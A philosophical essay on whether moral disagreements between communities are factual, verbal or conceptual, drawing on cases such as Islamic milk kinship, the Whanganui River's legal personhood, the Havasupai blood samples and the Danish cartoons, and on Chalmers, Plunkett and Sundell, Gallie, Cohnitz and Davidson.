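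A doctor and a jurist could agree on every fact about the milk, and agree that a baby's life comes first and that incest is a grave wrong, yet still disagree about whether the boy and girl were siblings. A milk bank can often end the practical dispute anyway by ensuring that nobody becomes a sibling under the local jurists' criteria, but this depends on trust. In Pakistan, the dispute shifted from who counts as kin to whether a milk bank could follow the agreed procedures, and religious authorities withdrew a fatwa in the bank's favour after they lost confidence that it could.

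The category also affects what parents want. In *Knowledge, perceptions, and support for human milk banking among Saudi mothers*, 37.7 per cent of the mothers supported milk banks. Those worried about milk kinship had 98.6 per cent lower odds of supporting them than those who saw no religious problem. But mothers who accepted banks on condition that a baby had at most four feeds from any donor were not significantly less supportive, so the limit seems to have resolved the problem for them.

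### Personhood: the Whanganui River

The Whanganui River flows from the mountains of New Zealand's North Island to the Tasman Sea. The Māori tribes of the river, the Whanganui iwi, had many grievances against the Crown, the New Zealand state in law. According to the introduction to the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill*, these mainly concerned how the Crown had gained control of the river. The grievances included the removal of minerals and traditional structures, and the diversion of the headwaters for hydroelectric power. The NZ Herald reported that the iwi had fought for recognition of their relationship with the river since the 1870s. The settlement included NZ$80 million in redress and NZ$30 million towards a fund for the river's health.

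New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* gives the Whanganui River, under the name Te Awa Tupua, "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in law, as a company does when it owns a building or owes a debt. Kelly (2020), in a journal of Māori and Indigenous issues, describes this as the first time any country had extended legal personhood to a river.

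The older law allowed people to divide a river, so one person could own part of the bed while another held a right to take water. Section 12 of the Act records the iwi's understanding that the river is "an indivisible and living whole" with physical and metaphysical elements. Section 13 adds four values, including "I am the River and the River is me".

The wrong done by diverting a river's headwaters depends on which description one accepts. If the river is a collection of resources, the diversion reduces the flow downstream, and the people who used the water may deserve compensation. If the river is one living whole that includes its people, the diversion injures the river, and its people as part of it. Paying for the lost water could make up for the first wrong and leave the second unaddressed.

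Legal personality expresses only part of this understanding. Sections 12 and 13 describe the understanding without using the word "person", which appears in section 14. This suggests that Parliament used personality to give legal effect to an understanding it had already described. Personality does capture the idea that the river has its own interests, which someone can defend even when no human property is damaged.

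Legal personhood is a worse fit for the idea that the river and its people are not separate. Companies are made legal persons largely to separate them from their shareholders. A legal person also needs someone to act for it, so the Act creates an office called Te Pou Tupua to be the river's "human face". Two people share the office. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, and a minister nominates the other on behalf of the Crown, whose conduct had caused the claims. Legislators therefore had to decide who may speak for a river as well as who may speak for a community.

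The law also still divides the river, even though it recognises it as indivisible. New Zealand's Parliament transferred only the Crown-owned parts of the riverbed to Te Awa Tupua. Existing private property rights in the river and existing rights to water remain unless the Act expressly provides otherwise. A later bill, the *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill*, needed a clause for land whose legal description might include part of the riverbed. Officials making decisions about the river must take its status and values into account, more strictly under some statutes than others, but they keep their discretion. The tie between the river and its people therefore has some legal force, but does not give them ownership of the water.

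A press report, *New Zealand river recognised as 'legal person'* (2017), described the Act as combining "Western legal precedent with Maori mysticism". This wording presents the Crown's contribution as law and the iwi's as belief, just as the ethnographer presents the woman's view as belief when he writes that she "believes" her tree is a spirit. But the iwi were making a claim about what the river is and what people owe it, and so was the Crown when it divided the river into bed and water.

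The iwi's understanding is one of several that reject the idea of a self-contained individual, but these traditions differ about personhood. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that in traditional African thought the community comes first and a human being gradually becomes a person by taking on communal obligations. In his account, people can be better or worse at this, and can fail. A newborn is human but not yet a person in the full sense. As evidence, Menkiti cited burial customs in which communities mourned an old person's death elaborately and an infant's with much less ceremony.

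The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought Menkiti's account gave the community too much power. Drawing on Akan thought, he argued that a human being is a person from the start because of capacities such as reason and a moral sense, which the community helps to develop but does not create. When Akan speakers say a cruel man is "not a person", Gyekye took them to be judging his character, not denying that he is a person. On Gyekye's view, a person can therefore criticise the community and hold rights against it. On Menkiti's, it is harder to see what standing someone who had rejected the community's obligations would have to object.

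Neither Gyekye's account nor Menkiti's would make the Whanganui River a person. The capacities Gyekye describes are human ones, and Menkiti was wary of extending the moral language of persons even to animals. Both asked how a community helps to make a human being a person, whereas the river's third value concerns an identity between a people and a river, so calling all three "communal personhood" would hide this difference.

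If the Crown and the iwi had agreed on how much water the power scheme diverted and had cared equally about the river's health, they would have settled much of their dispute, because the Crown's own law could describe it as wrong to take control of a river from the people who lived by it. But even if the river had been clean and full, the iwi could still have objected to the Crown owning parts of it. That disagreement is about what a river is and who can have what relationship with it.

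### Consent: the Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai live in the Grand Canyon in Arizona. When the dispute began, about half of the tribe's women and 45 per cent of its men had diabetes. Drabiak-Syed (2010), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, describes how a member, Mabel Hanna, asked John Martin for help in 1989. Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, had worked in the tribe's village since 1963. He brought in the geneticist Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her that the tribe would not be interested.

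Three kinds of consent matter in what followed. Individual consent is a person's agreement to take part in a particular study. Broad consent is a person's agreement to a range of future studies that may not have been planned yet. Community consent is a group's decision to allow research on the group, made through whatever body acts for it.

In 1990, Martin wrote to the Tribal Council about a diabetes project and repeatedly told council members that the project's only purpose was diabetes. The council's permission was therefore a narrow community consent. But more than a hundred people signed forms describing the research as a study of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", which was close to broad consent. Kevin Zuerlein, the psychiatrist who collected the forms, recalled telling people that the project concerned diabetes, though he also mentioned schizophrenia and depression as complicated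 diseases. From 1991 to 1994 his successor, Daniel Benyshek, asked only for spoken consent because people hesitated to sign and he didn't know he needed written consent. According to *Informed consent process at center of another suit*, the tribe later counted nearly 400 samples from more than 180 donors.

The geneticists did not find the link to diabetes they were looking for. Researchers later used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* notes that the university's ethics board had approved research on schizophrenia as well as diabetes. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned about the other studies at a dissertation presentation in 2003 (*Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*), and lawsuits followed.

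Much of this was wrong by the researchers' own standards. If a donor agrees to a diabetes study and her blood goes to a schizophrenia study, that use exceeds her consent. The university could cite the wording of the form, and the donors what people had told them. Both sides were using the ordinary category of individual consent and disagreeing about what the donors had agreed to.

Only community consent reveals the wrong that would remain even if every donor had read the broad form, understood it and happily signed. None of the donors could then complain that the later studies were unauthorised. But a finding about inbreeding among the Havasupai also describes people who never gave blood, including some who had refused. A study of the tribe's migration from Asia contradicts the tribe's account of its origins in the Grand Canyon, whoever supplied the samples. Chicago-Kent College of Law's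 *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009) quotes one member's complaint that the researchers had "challenged our identity and our origins with our own blood".

Drabiak-Syed distinguishes injuries to the group, to its culture and to people's dignity, and argues that American law and research ethics did not properly account for them. The rules could cover physical risk to a donor, disclosure of a donor's private information, use of a sample without valid consent, and the stigma of a schizophrenia study insofar as it affected a donor. They were much harder to apply to stigma attached to the whole tribe, or to damage to its account of its origins. The blood also had a spiritual meaning for the Havasupai, so careless use of it could be a wrong even if no information leaked and nobody suffered any consequence.

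Researchers usually protect privacy by removing names from samples, but that doesn't solve these problems. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that American regulators did not apply the rules on human subjects to research on samples that nobody could link to a person. A laboratory could therefore remove every donor's name and leave "Havasupai" on the tube, and the tribe would still be exposed to whatever the researchers published about it.

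The courts handled the dispute through claims available under existing law. A federal judge dismissed the individuals' claims about informed consent and breach of fiduciary duty, the special duty of loyalty that a trustee, for example, owes. A lower state court ruled that the plaintiffs hadn't complied with a state law on giving notice of a claim, but the Arizona Court of Appeals revived the case in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, report that the university settled on 20 April 2010, agreeing to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe. It also returned the remaining blood.

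The money compensated individuals, while the return of the blood came closer to acknowledging what the tribe believed it had lost. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether researchers can wrong a tribe beyond the wrongs to its members. Written guidelines only partly address such harms. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities* reviewed 38 of them and found general promises to protect a people's culture from harm, often without instructions for doing so. Some guidelines recommended broad consent to unspecified "future research", which would have allowed the studies that the Havasupai objected to.

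Agreement on facts and weights would have resolved more of this dispute than of the one over milk siblings. The two sides could have settled the complaint about schizophrenia research without any new category if they had agreed on what the donors were told and on how serious a broken promise is. They would still have disagreed about migration research, even if every donor had properly consented to it. A geneticist might accept that the migration research injured the tribe but value the knowledge more, and that would be a disagreement about weights. The disagreement is ontological only if the geneticist denies that a group can be injured or that a researcher could need its permission.

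### Offence: the Danish cartoons

In September 2005 the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* published cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad, one of which showed him with a bomb in his turban. Large protests, some violent, followed in 2006. When Danish newspapers reprinted the bomb cartoon in 2008, the anthropologist Saba Mahmood was doing fieldwork in Cairo. *Religious Reason and Secular Affect* (Mahmood 2009) reports a man in his sixties saying that ridicule of his own dead parents would have wounded him less.

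Most commentators treated the affair as a conflict between free speech and a religious taboo. In their view, the newspaper had broken some Muslims' rule against pictures of the Prophet, and the question was whether people outside the religion had to obey it. Mahmood argues that this misses what many devout Muslims felt. They try to live as the Prophet lived, down to how he ate, dressed, slept and spoke to his enemies. Because they model themselves on him as well as holding beliefs about him, they feel an insult to him as an injury to part of who they are.

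To explain this relation, Mahmood borrows the Greek word *schesis*, which Aristotle used for a way of being related to something. Byzantine Christians later used it to defend holy images, arguing that an image and the person it depicts differ in nature but are joined in a living relation. Mahmood argues that a Muslim can feel wounded by a drawing of the Prophet without confusing the drawing with him, because the injury is to the believer's relation with him. It seems like confusion to a modern Protestant or secular viewer, who tends to assume that a picture merely stands for something and that people can choose how to read it. Mahmood does not claim that this injury explains all the protests, which had many motives.

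The category of blasphemy does not cover this injury because it defines the wrong as breaking a prohibition. Hate speech does not cover it either, for a different reason. Some Muslims argued that the cartoons were racist because they portrayed Muslims in general as terrorists. Legal critics replied that people can change their religion but not their race, so an attack on religion is an attack on an opinion. Mahmood rejects the idea that religion is simply a set of opinions that people choose. But even if a court accepted the charge of racism, it would protect Muslims from contempt and hostility without needing to consider their relation to the Prophet.

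Mahmood also examines the argument from public order. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Austria's seizure of a film that satirised God, Jesus and Mary, noting that most people in Tyrol, where the film was to be shown, were Roman Catholics. In 2005 it upheld Turkey's ban on a book that offended the country's Muslim majority. The court accepted that speech can injure religious feelings, but its concern for social peace tends to favour the feelings of the majority, which puts Muslims in Europe at a disadvantage. Mahmood therefore expects little from the law. To bring the injury to court, believers would have to describe it as something else, and she thinks the original injury would be lost in the process. She hopes instead for a change in the majority's moral sensibilities.

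The political theorist Andrew March disagrees with Mahmood about both the injury and what follows from it. *Can We All Treat Blasphemy as Taboo?* (March, 2018) sets out several things that classical Muslim jurists thought speech could harm: the Prophet's right to honour, which continues after his death; Islam as a public good, which depends on people's trust in the Prophet; and believers' feelings. Some jurists treated insults to the Prophet as punishable by death, whatever the speaker had intended. These legal views reflect a different strand of Muslim devotion from the one Mahmood describes, and they are hard to reconcile with her claim that the wound has nothing to do with blame or reparation.

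The difference affects who the victim is. If the Prophet himself suffers the injury, a secular Dane will deny that there is a victim, much as the Americans denied that the Hindu widow's dead husband was one. Mahmood's version is harder to dismiss this way because the injured person is a living believer.

An essay on The Immanent Frame, an online forum about religion and secularism, challenges her claim that European law cannot understand such an injury. In November 2010, police arrested two British Muslims, accusing them of burning large poppies, the emblem of remembrance for the war dead, and chanting through the two-minute silence at a Remembrance Day ceremony. A court convicted one of them of burning the poppies and fined him £50. A soldier's grandson had testified that the sight made him feel "sick inside", and the judge stressed what the occasion meant to Britons. According to the essay,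 the language of both was almost identical to Mahmood's.

This is good evidence that Europeans can feel and describe an injury to a cherished attachment, but weaker evidence that the law protects the attachment itself, because the offence was behaviour likely to distress people who were present. The essay also distinguishes forcing an insult on people in a public place from printing it in a newspaper they can ignore. Urbanski (2022), in *Is Secularism Too Western?*, adds a comparison with disputes over pictures of the Virgin Mary in Eastern Europe, and finds that the religious sensibilities converge. If so, the division between those who recognise this injury and those who don't cannot simply be one between Islam and Europe. Jansen, in *Postsecularism, Piety and Fanaticism*, similarly criticises Mahmood for replacing a division between the secular and the religious with one between the secular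 and the pious.

March's main objection is that people owe respect to one another but not to everything that others love or revere. Otherwise, anyone could put a belief beyond criticism by calling it sacred. His *Speech and the Sacred* (2012) argues that this holds even if religious attachments are habits that nobody chose. He does recognise a different wrong. If I care about my Muslim neighbours, or share a society with them, mocking what they love may damage a relationship I have reason to protect. This wrong depends on who is speaking to whom, so the same joke might be acceptable from a novelist but shameful from a friend.

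Mahmood and March could agree that the cartoons caused real pain, and could give equal weight to freedom of speech and to injuries to persons. They would still disagree, because March treats an attachment as something a person has, while Mahmood treats the relation to the Prophet as part of the person. If she is right, March cannot separate respect for the believer from respect for the relation as cleanly as he wants to.

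Resolving that disagreement would not decide whether a newspaper may print the cartoons. Someone could accept everything Mahmood says about the injury and still think free speech matters more. She does not ask for a ban herself, and March thinks people sometimes have good reason to hold back. An editor who took either view seriously might leave the cartoons out, but the editor would be sparing readers an injury to who they are only if Mahmood is right.

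## Whether these disputes are only about words

A sceptic might say that the hospital and the jurists never disagreed about the milk siblings. The hospital uses "sibling" only for relatives by birth or adoption and the jurists use it more broadly, so both can be right. In the same way, a Londoner and a New Yorker can both be right when they argue about whether a packet of crisps contains chips. On this view the dispute is verbal, meaning that it exists only because the parties use a word differently.

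The same charge applies to "harm":

1. Community A applies "harm" only to what happens to individual people. Community B also applies it to what happens to a family's good name.
2. What a word means in a community depends on what its members apply it to.
3. So "harm" means one thing in A and another in B.
4. Two people disagree only if one of them asserts what the other denies.
5. When someone from B says "that was a harm" and someone from A says "no, it wasn't", each speaks in his own sense, and both may be speaking the truth.
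6. So they do not disagree. They are talking past each other.

The premise about meaning is too simple. As the philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Verbal Disputes*, two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer apply the word to different people, but they may mean the same thing by it and disagree about what he did. The premise should instead concern how people apply a word once they agree on the facts. Experiments would have to show how often communities still differ then, but A and B are defined as differing in this way, so the charge still holds.

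### Barring the word

Chalmers starts with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north, east, south and then west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. People who disagree about the answer have nothing left to argue about once they distinguish the two senses.

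For Chalmers, a dispute is verbal when it arises wholly from disagreement about what a word means. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is arguing. If one onlooker thought the animal was a mouse, the same sentence about the squirrel could start a factual dispute. So nobody can say in general whether "Is shame a harm?" is a verbal question.

People are often bad at defining their own words, so Chalmers proposes a test that does not require definitions, which he calls the method of elimination. The two sides stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, this means that if they came to agree on the new sentence, they would agree on the old one too. If the new sentence contains another suspicious word, they bar that word as well and repeat the test. The disagreement is real if they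 can find such a sentence and, with one exception, verbal if they can't.

People arguing about whether a defendant is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether the defendant held the knife. But if people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet already agree about its size and orbit, they will struggle to find anything to disagree about without the word "planet", except how astronomers should use it.

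For disputes about what something is, Chalmers also proposes replacing the disputed word with subscripted terms. One philosopher might say that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They would call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and stop using "freedom". They may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. But if they agree about what each kind makes possible and how valuable it is, their dispute was only about the word. Chalmers argues that any remaining disagreement about which one is *really* freedom can only be about how people use or think with the word, which linguists and psychologists can study.

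The exception is for words too basic to replace. A follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, may agree on every non-moral fact about a lie and disagree about whether it was right. If they are barred from using "right", "ought" and every other moral word, they can no longer state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks this is because they have run out of vocabulary, not because the dispute is verbal, as the rule would imply. He calls a concept bedrock if disputes about it cannot be clarified in more basic terms. His candidates include certain uses of "ought", "conscious" and "exist". "Car" is not bedrock, because people who agreed on everything else about a vehicle could disagree only about whether the word applied to it. He has no foolproof way of telling which concepts are bedrock, and he admits he cannot conclusively refute someone who thinks that concepts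 form a web with no bottom layer.

### Is it a harm to expose a family to shame?

Suppose Nora truthfully tells a newspaper that her late father stole from a charity. Her relatives have moved abroad and will never hear about the article, but the town where they used to live now despises the family. One neighbour says Nora has harmed her family, while another says she has harmed nobody.

The neighbours could stop using "harm", "hurt", "injure", "damage" and "victim", and use two defined terms instead. Harm₁ is making a living person worse off in body, feelings or prospects. Harm₂ is either harm₁ or lowering a family's standing. If the neighbours disagree about whether the story might reach a cousin's employer, they have a factual dispute about harm₁. But if they agree it never will, they can also agree that Nora caused harm₂ and not harm₁, since the town thinks less of the family and no living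 relative is worse off.

The neighbours can still ask whether Nora had any reason to keep quiet for the family's sake, and whether she owes them anything now. The second neighbour might say that Nora wronged the family and should make amends, but that "harm" is an odd word for what she did. If the first neighbour is satisfied with that, they disagreed only about the word.

If the second neighbour says that Nora owes nothing, the neighbours have a real disagreement, but Chalmers's method does not show what kind. The second neighbour may think that a family's name counts for something but that the truth about the charity counts for more, which is a weight disagreement. Or he may think that a family is nothing more than its members, so if none of them is affected, nobody is wronged. In that case the neighbours have an ontological disagreement about whether a family can be owed anything that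 its members are not. They can state it better in these terms than they could with "harm".

The same test shows that the dispute over the milk siblings is not only about words. Without the word "sibling", the doctor still sees no reason why the couple should not marry, and the jurist still says they must not.

### Disagreeing without sharing a meaning

In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) attack a different premise of the charge, that people disagree only if one asserts what the other denies. They begin with a story from R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952), though they reject its stereotype of native peoples. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals who, like him, use "good" as a general word of praise. He applies it to the meek and gentle, while they apply it to bold, burly people who collect more scalps than average.

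Hare imagined a missionary who calls scalping bad and cannibals who call it good. He argued that if "good" meant whatever each side applies it to, the cannibals' word would mean something like "productive of maximum scalps", and the two sides would not be disagreeing. Hare thought they obviously do disagree. He concluded that they mean the same thing by "good", because both use it to commend.

Hare and the sceptic both assume that real disagreement requires shared meaning. The sceptic infers that people who mean different things by a word do not really disagree. Hare infers that since they do disagree, they must mean the same thing. Plunkett and Sundell reject the assumption. In one of their examples, someone says that there is one proton in a helium nucleus, and someone else replies that there are two. On a common theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences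 are true. The speakers still disagree, because the first believes, and conveys, that there is exactly one. On Plunkett and Sundell's account, people disagree when they accept things that cannot rationally go together, such as conflicting beliefs or plans, even if the literal meanings of their sentences do not conflict.

The helium speakers mean the same thing by their words, but Plunkett and Sundell argue that people can also disagree when they mean different things. Suppose one speaker says that waterboarding is torture, following the United Nations definition, which covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to punish or to get information. Another denies it, following a definition once used by the US Justice Department, which required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent loss of a significant bodily function. Each may be right by his own definition.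 But they disagree about which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners, and each promotes his view by using the word his way. This is a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which speakers use a word in rival ways to argue about how it should be used.

Such speakers have good reason to refuse subscripts, because "torture₂" would not have the same legal and moral force as "torture". Chalmers is closer to Plunkett and Sundell here than he may seem. He would call the question verbal but not *merely* verbal, since a great deal can depend on what a community agrees to call torture. Calling something "harm" has consequences too. People who accept that someone has done harm usually accept that he should stop, apologise or pay, so a neighbour who insists on using the word for Nora's case may be asking the town to respond in one of those ways.

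Marques (2017), in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that negotiating over a word is neither sufficient nor necessary for a dispute about value. She is responding to Sundell's stronger claim, made in 2016, that such negotiations account for evaluative disputes about beauty and taste. To show that negotiation is not sufficient, she imagines a shallow and sexist art critic who refuses to praise an exceptional painter until she seduces him, and then writes that her painting is beautiful. If nothing in the meaning of "beautiful" requires an aesthetic standard, his infatuation is as good a basis as any for deciding how to use the word. He could negotiate over "beautiful" without considering the painting's merits. Similarly, an insurer might refuse to call family shame a harm because it would then have to pay claims.

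To show that negotiation is not necessary, Marques describes two people who agree on all the formal features of a painting but disagree about whether it is beautiful. They are not talking to each other and have no shared purpose that requires them to coordinate their words, so they have nothing to negotiate. She cites experiments by Liao, McNally and Meskin suggesting that words like "beautiful" depend on fairly stable standards, whereas "tall" and "long" depend on the immediate context. She conjectures that her conclusion extends to other kinds of value, but does not argue for this in detail.

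Plunkett and Sundell's earlier paper suggests a reply to the case of the critic by separating the topic of a dispute from the motives for having it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they need to buy a car, but the argument is still about Subarus. Similarly, the insurer may argue over "harm" to save money, but the topic is still which concept should guide how people treat one another, and saving the insurer money is a poor reason for choosing one. The reply works only if both sides want to use the word for the same purpose. If one neighbour uses "harm" to decide who gets compensation and the other uses it to decide who should feel guilty, they may be talking past each other again.

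The paper also addresses disagreement between people who have never talked. It describes two imaginary planets. On one, "morally right" means producing the most overall utility, while on the other it means conforming to Kant's categorical imperative. The inhabitants hold incompatible views about which concept should guide their lives before they have heard of one another, so they can disagree without negotiating.

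Marques may still be right that some disputes about value are simply about value, and Plunkett and Sundell accept that not every such dispute is a negotiation. Neither point supports the sceptic's claim that a difference in meaning always rules out disagreement, and the argument about waterboarding is a counterexample to it.

### One contested concept or two

People who apply a word differently may also share a concept and be fighting over it. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that this is the normal condition of concepts such as art, democracy and social justice. He set seven conditions:

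- The concept credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
- The achievement is complex, and its value belongs to the whole.
- People can describe it in different ways, by ranking its parts differently.
- It is open to revision as circumstances change, in ways that nobody can predict.
- Each party knows that others contest its use, and has some grasp of their criteria.
- All of them trace the concept to an exemplar whose authority they accept.
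- Their competition plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

Two supporters of democracy might agree that it lets citizens remove their government and take part in politics as equals. One gives more weight to removing the government and the other to equal participation, so they disagree about whether a particular country is a democracy. Because the weights determine where the boundary of the category falls, a disagreement about how to weigh features can also be a disagreement about what belongs in the category.

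The concept of harm fits Gallie's conditions badly. Harm is not an achievement, though later writers have relaxed the requirement that the concept be one of praise. Everyone accepts a broken leg as a standard case of harm, but nobody treats it as an authority. Milk kinship is not an achievement either, but the jurists' debate about it has two of the features that matter most. The jurists all appeal to the same scripture, and they know one another's opinions about whether five feeds or fifteen create the bond. They share one concept and disagree about whom it applies to. Giving them separate terms, "sibling₅" and "sibling₁₅", would not settle the dispute, because each jurist claims to say what the scripture requires.

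The hospital, by contrast, does not claim to interpret the Qur'an, and no reading of the Qur'an would show that it had misapplied its own category. The hospital and the jurists use one word for two concepts, which subscripts would accurately distinguish. On this account, parties share a concept when something they both answer to could show one of them to be mistaken. The hospital's dispute with the jurists is still not merely verbal, because they disagree about the marriage.

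### When new words do not help

Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, thinks the exception for bedrock concepts is too generous. Philosophers usually argue about fundamental matters in fundamental terms, so the exception would protect most of their disputes from the suspicion that they are about concepts rather than the world.

Cohnitz takes an example from Chalmers. Humans say that there are two objects on a table with two apples on it, while Martians say that there are three, because they count the two apples together as a further object. They could agree that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects" and end the dispute. But the human may still insist that there is really no third object, and the Martian that there really is. Cohnitz suggests that they may have different basic concepts of existence, and that neither may be able to acquire the other's.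 If so, they are still talking past each other, but they can't discover this by introducing new vocabulary.

Cohnitz calls this a deep conceptual disagreement. In a shallow one, the parties could all grasp the different meanings, and fully rational parties would stop disagreeing once somebody pointed them out. Only shallow disagreements produce merely verbal disputes. Deep ones also come from a difference in meaning, but distinguishing the meanings doesn't resolve them.

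Nora's neighbours could be in this position. One says that there is a family over and above its members, and the other that there is not, much like the Martian and the human with the apples. They may share a concept of existence, in which case at least one of them is wrong, or they may not. Cohnitz concedes that tests of this kind cannot establish which, and that anyone who wants to call such a dispute merely conceptual needs independent evidence. (Whether two groups could differ so completely that translation failed, which Donald Davidson denied, is a further question.)

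Whether the two sides mean the same thing by their words matters less in a moral dispute than Cohnitz's example suggests. The human and the Martian can each keep their own count of the apples, but the neighbours may have to decide together whether the town's newspaper should print such stories. Even if the neighbours mean different things by "exist" and "owe", they disagree by Plunkett and Sundell's standard, because one plans to print the stories, the other plans not to, and they cannot carry out both plans.

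### A short test

Someone who suspects that a moral dispute is only about a word can try the following.

1. Describe what happened without the disputed word or its synonyms, until both sides accept the description. If they cannot agree on one, they may have a factual dispute to settle first.
2. Give each side's use of the word its own label, and ask both sides what should happen now. Who should stop, apologise, pay or be left alone? Then ask the same about two or three similar cases. If their answers match throughout, the dispute is probably verbal. It may still be worth having if a law or a contract contains the word.
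3. If their answers differ, ask the side that sees less wrong whether there is something there that counts for little, or nothing there to count. "It counts for little" indicates a weight disagreement. "There is nothing there" indicates an ontological one, unless both sides accept a test that could prove it false.

The similar cases help identify people who reach the same verdict for different reasons, as communities B and C did, but they cannot identify all of them.

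The test gives no answer when only words like "ought" and "exist" are left. The two sides would then say the same things whether they shared a concept and disagreed about the world or had a deep conceptual disagreement. The test also fails when barring a word leaves one side with nothing to say. A Brahman barred from mentioning pollution, or any kind of damage to the soul, might be unable to explain what is wrong with the son's chicken dinner. His silence would not mean that he and the Chicagoans disagreed only about a word.

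## Whether communities can have different conceptual schemes

The Brahman may be silent only because he lacks a good paraphrase, or because his concepts are so unlike the Chicagoans' that nothing they could say would express them. Philosophers use the term "conceptual scheme" for a whole system of concepts through which a group supposedly organises experience. If two communities had entirely different schemes, they could not understand each other's morals well enough to disagree about them. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can make sense of the idea of entirely different schemes, though his argument allows communities' concepts to differ a good deal.

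### Davidson's argument

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, doubted that the usual examples of different conceptual schemes show differences as large as they suggest, because the people who gave them could describe the supposedly foreign scheme in a familiar language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that the Hopi language contains a metaphysics too foreign to be matched with English, but he used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean. Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists before and after a revolution live in different worlds, but he described the earlier world in the later scientists' language.

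The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Two groups have different conceptual schemes only if nobody can translate their languages into each other.
2. Translation might fail completely or in part.
3. If it failed completely, we would have no good reason to think that the other group was speaking a language.
4. If it failed in part, we could make sense of the failure only against a background of broad agreement, and nothing would force us to call it a difference in concepts rather than in beliefs.
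5. So we could never be in a position to judge that other people's concepts are radically different from our own.

Davidson agrees that the third step would prove nothing if he had simply defined a language as something we can translate, so he looks for another way to recognise a language. One idea is to rely on intermediaries. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. Our only evidence would be our own translation of what the Saturnian told us, and we might begin to doubt that translation.

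Another idea is that a language is whatever organises the world or experience. But to organise something is to arrange the things in it. Someone asked to organise a closet itself, and not the shoes and shirts in it, would be baffled. So to say that a language organises the world, we must already have picked out the things it arranges, and we can only do that with concepts like our own.

Davidson also considers the proposal that a language is whatever fits experience. He argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is true, so a foreign scheme would be a set of sentences that are largely true but that we cannot translate. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth to yield, for each sentence, a statement of when it is true. For German, one such statement is that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, where the second half translates the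 German sentence. Davidson concludes that we cannot understand truth in a foreign language independently of translation, so we cannot use truth to identify a language that nobody can translate.

### The principle of charity

The fourth step depends on how people interpret one another. Suppose a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands.) He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from you.

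You can choose between these explanations because you already know a good deal about his language and beliefs. An interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a speaker's meanings or beliefs needs each to work out the other. Davidson's solution is for her to assume at the start that the speaker is right about most things, as she sees them, and to assign meanings to his words accordingly. This is the principle of charity. It is a requirement rather than a kindness, since an interpreter who rejected it could not begin. She can still conclude that the speaker is mistaken about something, as long as she can explain the mistake.

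*Perspectival Anthropology and the Method of Controlled Equivocation* (Viveiros de Castro 2004) describes how the Brazilian musician Milton Nascimento misunderstood a word during two weeks with the Cashinahua, an Amazonian people. They constantly called him *txai*, which he took to mean "brother", and he decided to name his next album after it. But a Cashinahua man would hardly ever call his own brother *txai*. He uses the word for his mother's father, his daughter's children, and his cross-cousins (the children of his father's sisters or mother's brothers). More generally, it covers men who are or could be his brothers-in-law. If *txai* meant "brother", the Cashinahua would regularly be wrong about their own families, so an interpreter who wants them to be mostly right will look for another meaning.

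### Testing the argument on kinship

Davidson's link between schemes and languages is too coarse to capture many disagreements about kinship. Two doctors in a London hospital may both speak English and still disagree about whether two babies nursed by the same woman are siblings. If schemes are as large as languages, these doctors share a scheme and disagree within it. Davidson was asking about something much larger than the categories a hospital or a jurist uses, so even if he is right, those categories can still differ.

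His claim about complete failure is more convincing. An ethnographer who could translate nothing could not tell a word for "uncle" from a word for "canoe". Even David Schneider could correct his own account of fathers on Yap only because he already understood much of what the islanders said.

The claim that partial failures of translation need a shared background also holds for *txai*. English has no single word for it, but English speakers can state the rule for using it because they and the Cashinahua both recognise men, women, births and marriages. Davidson expected cases like this, in which one language has a simple word whose extension no word in another language matches. He argued that we can notice the mismatch because both languages refer to the same objects.

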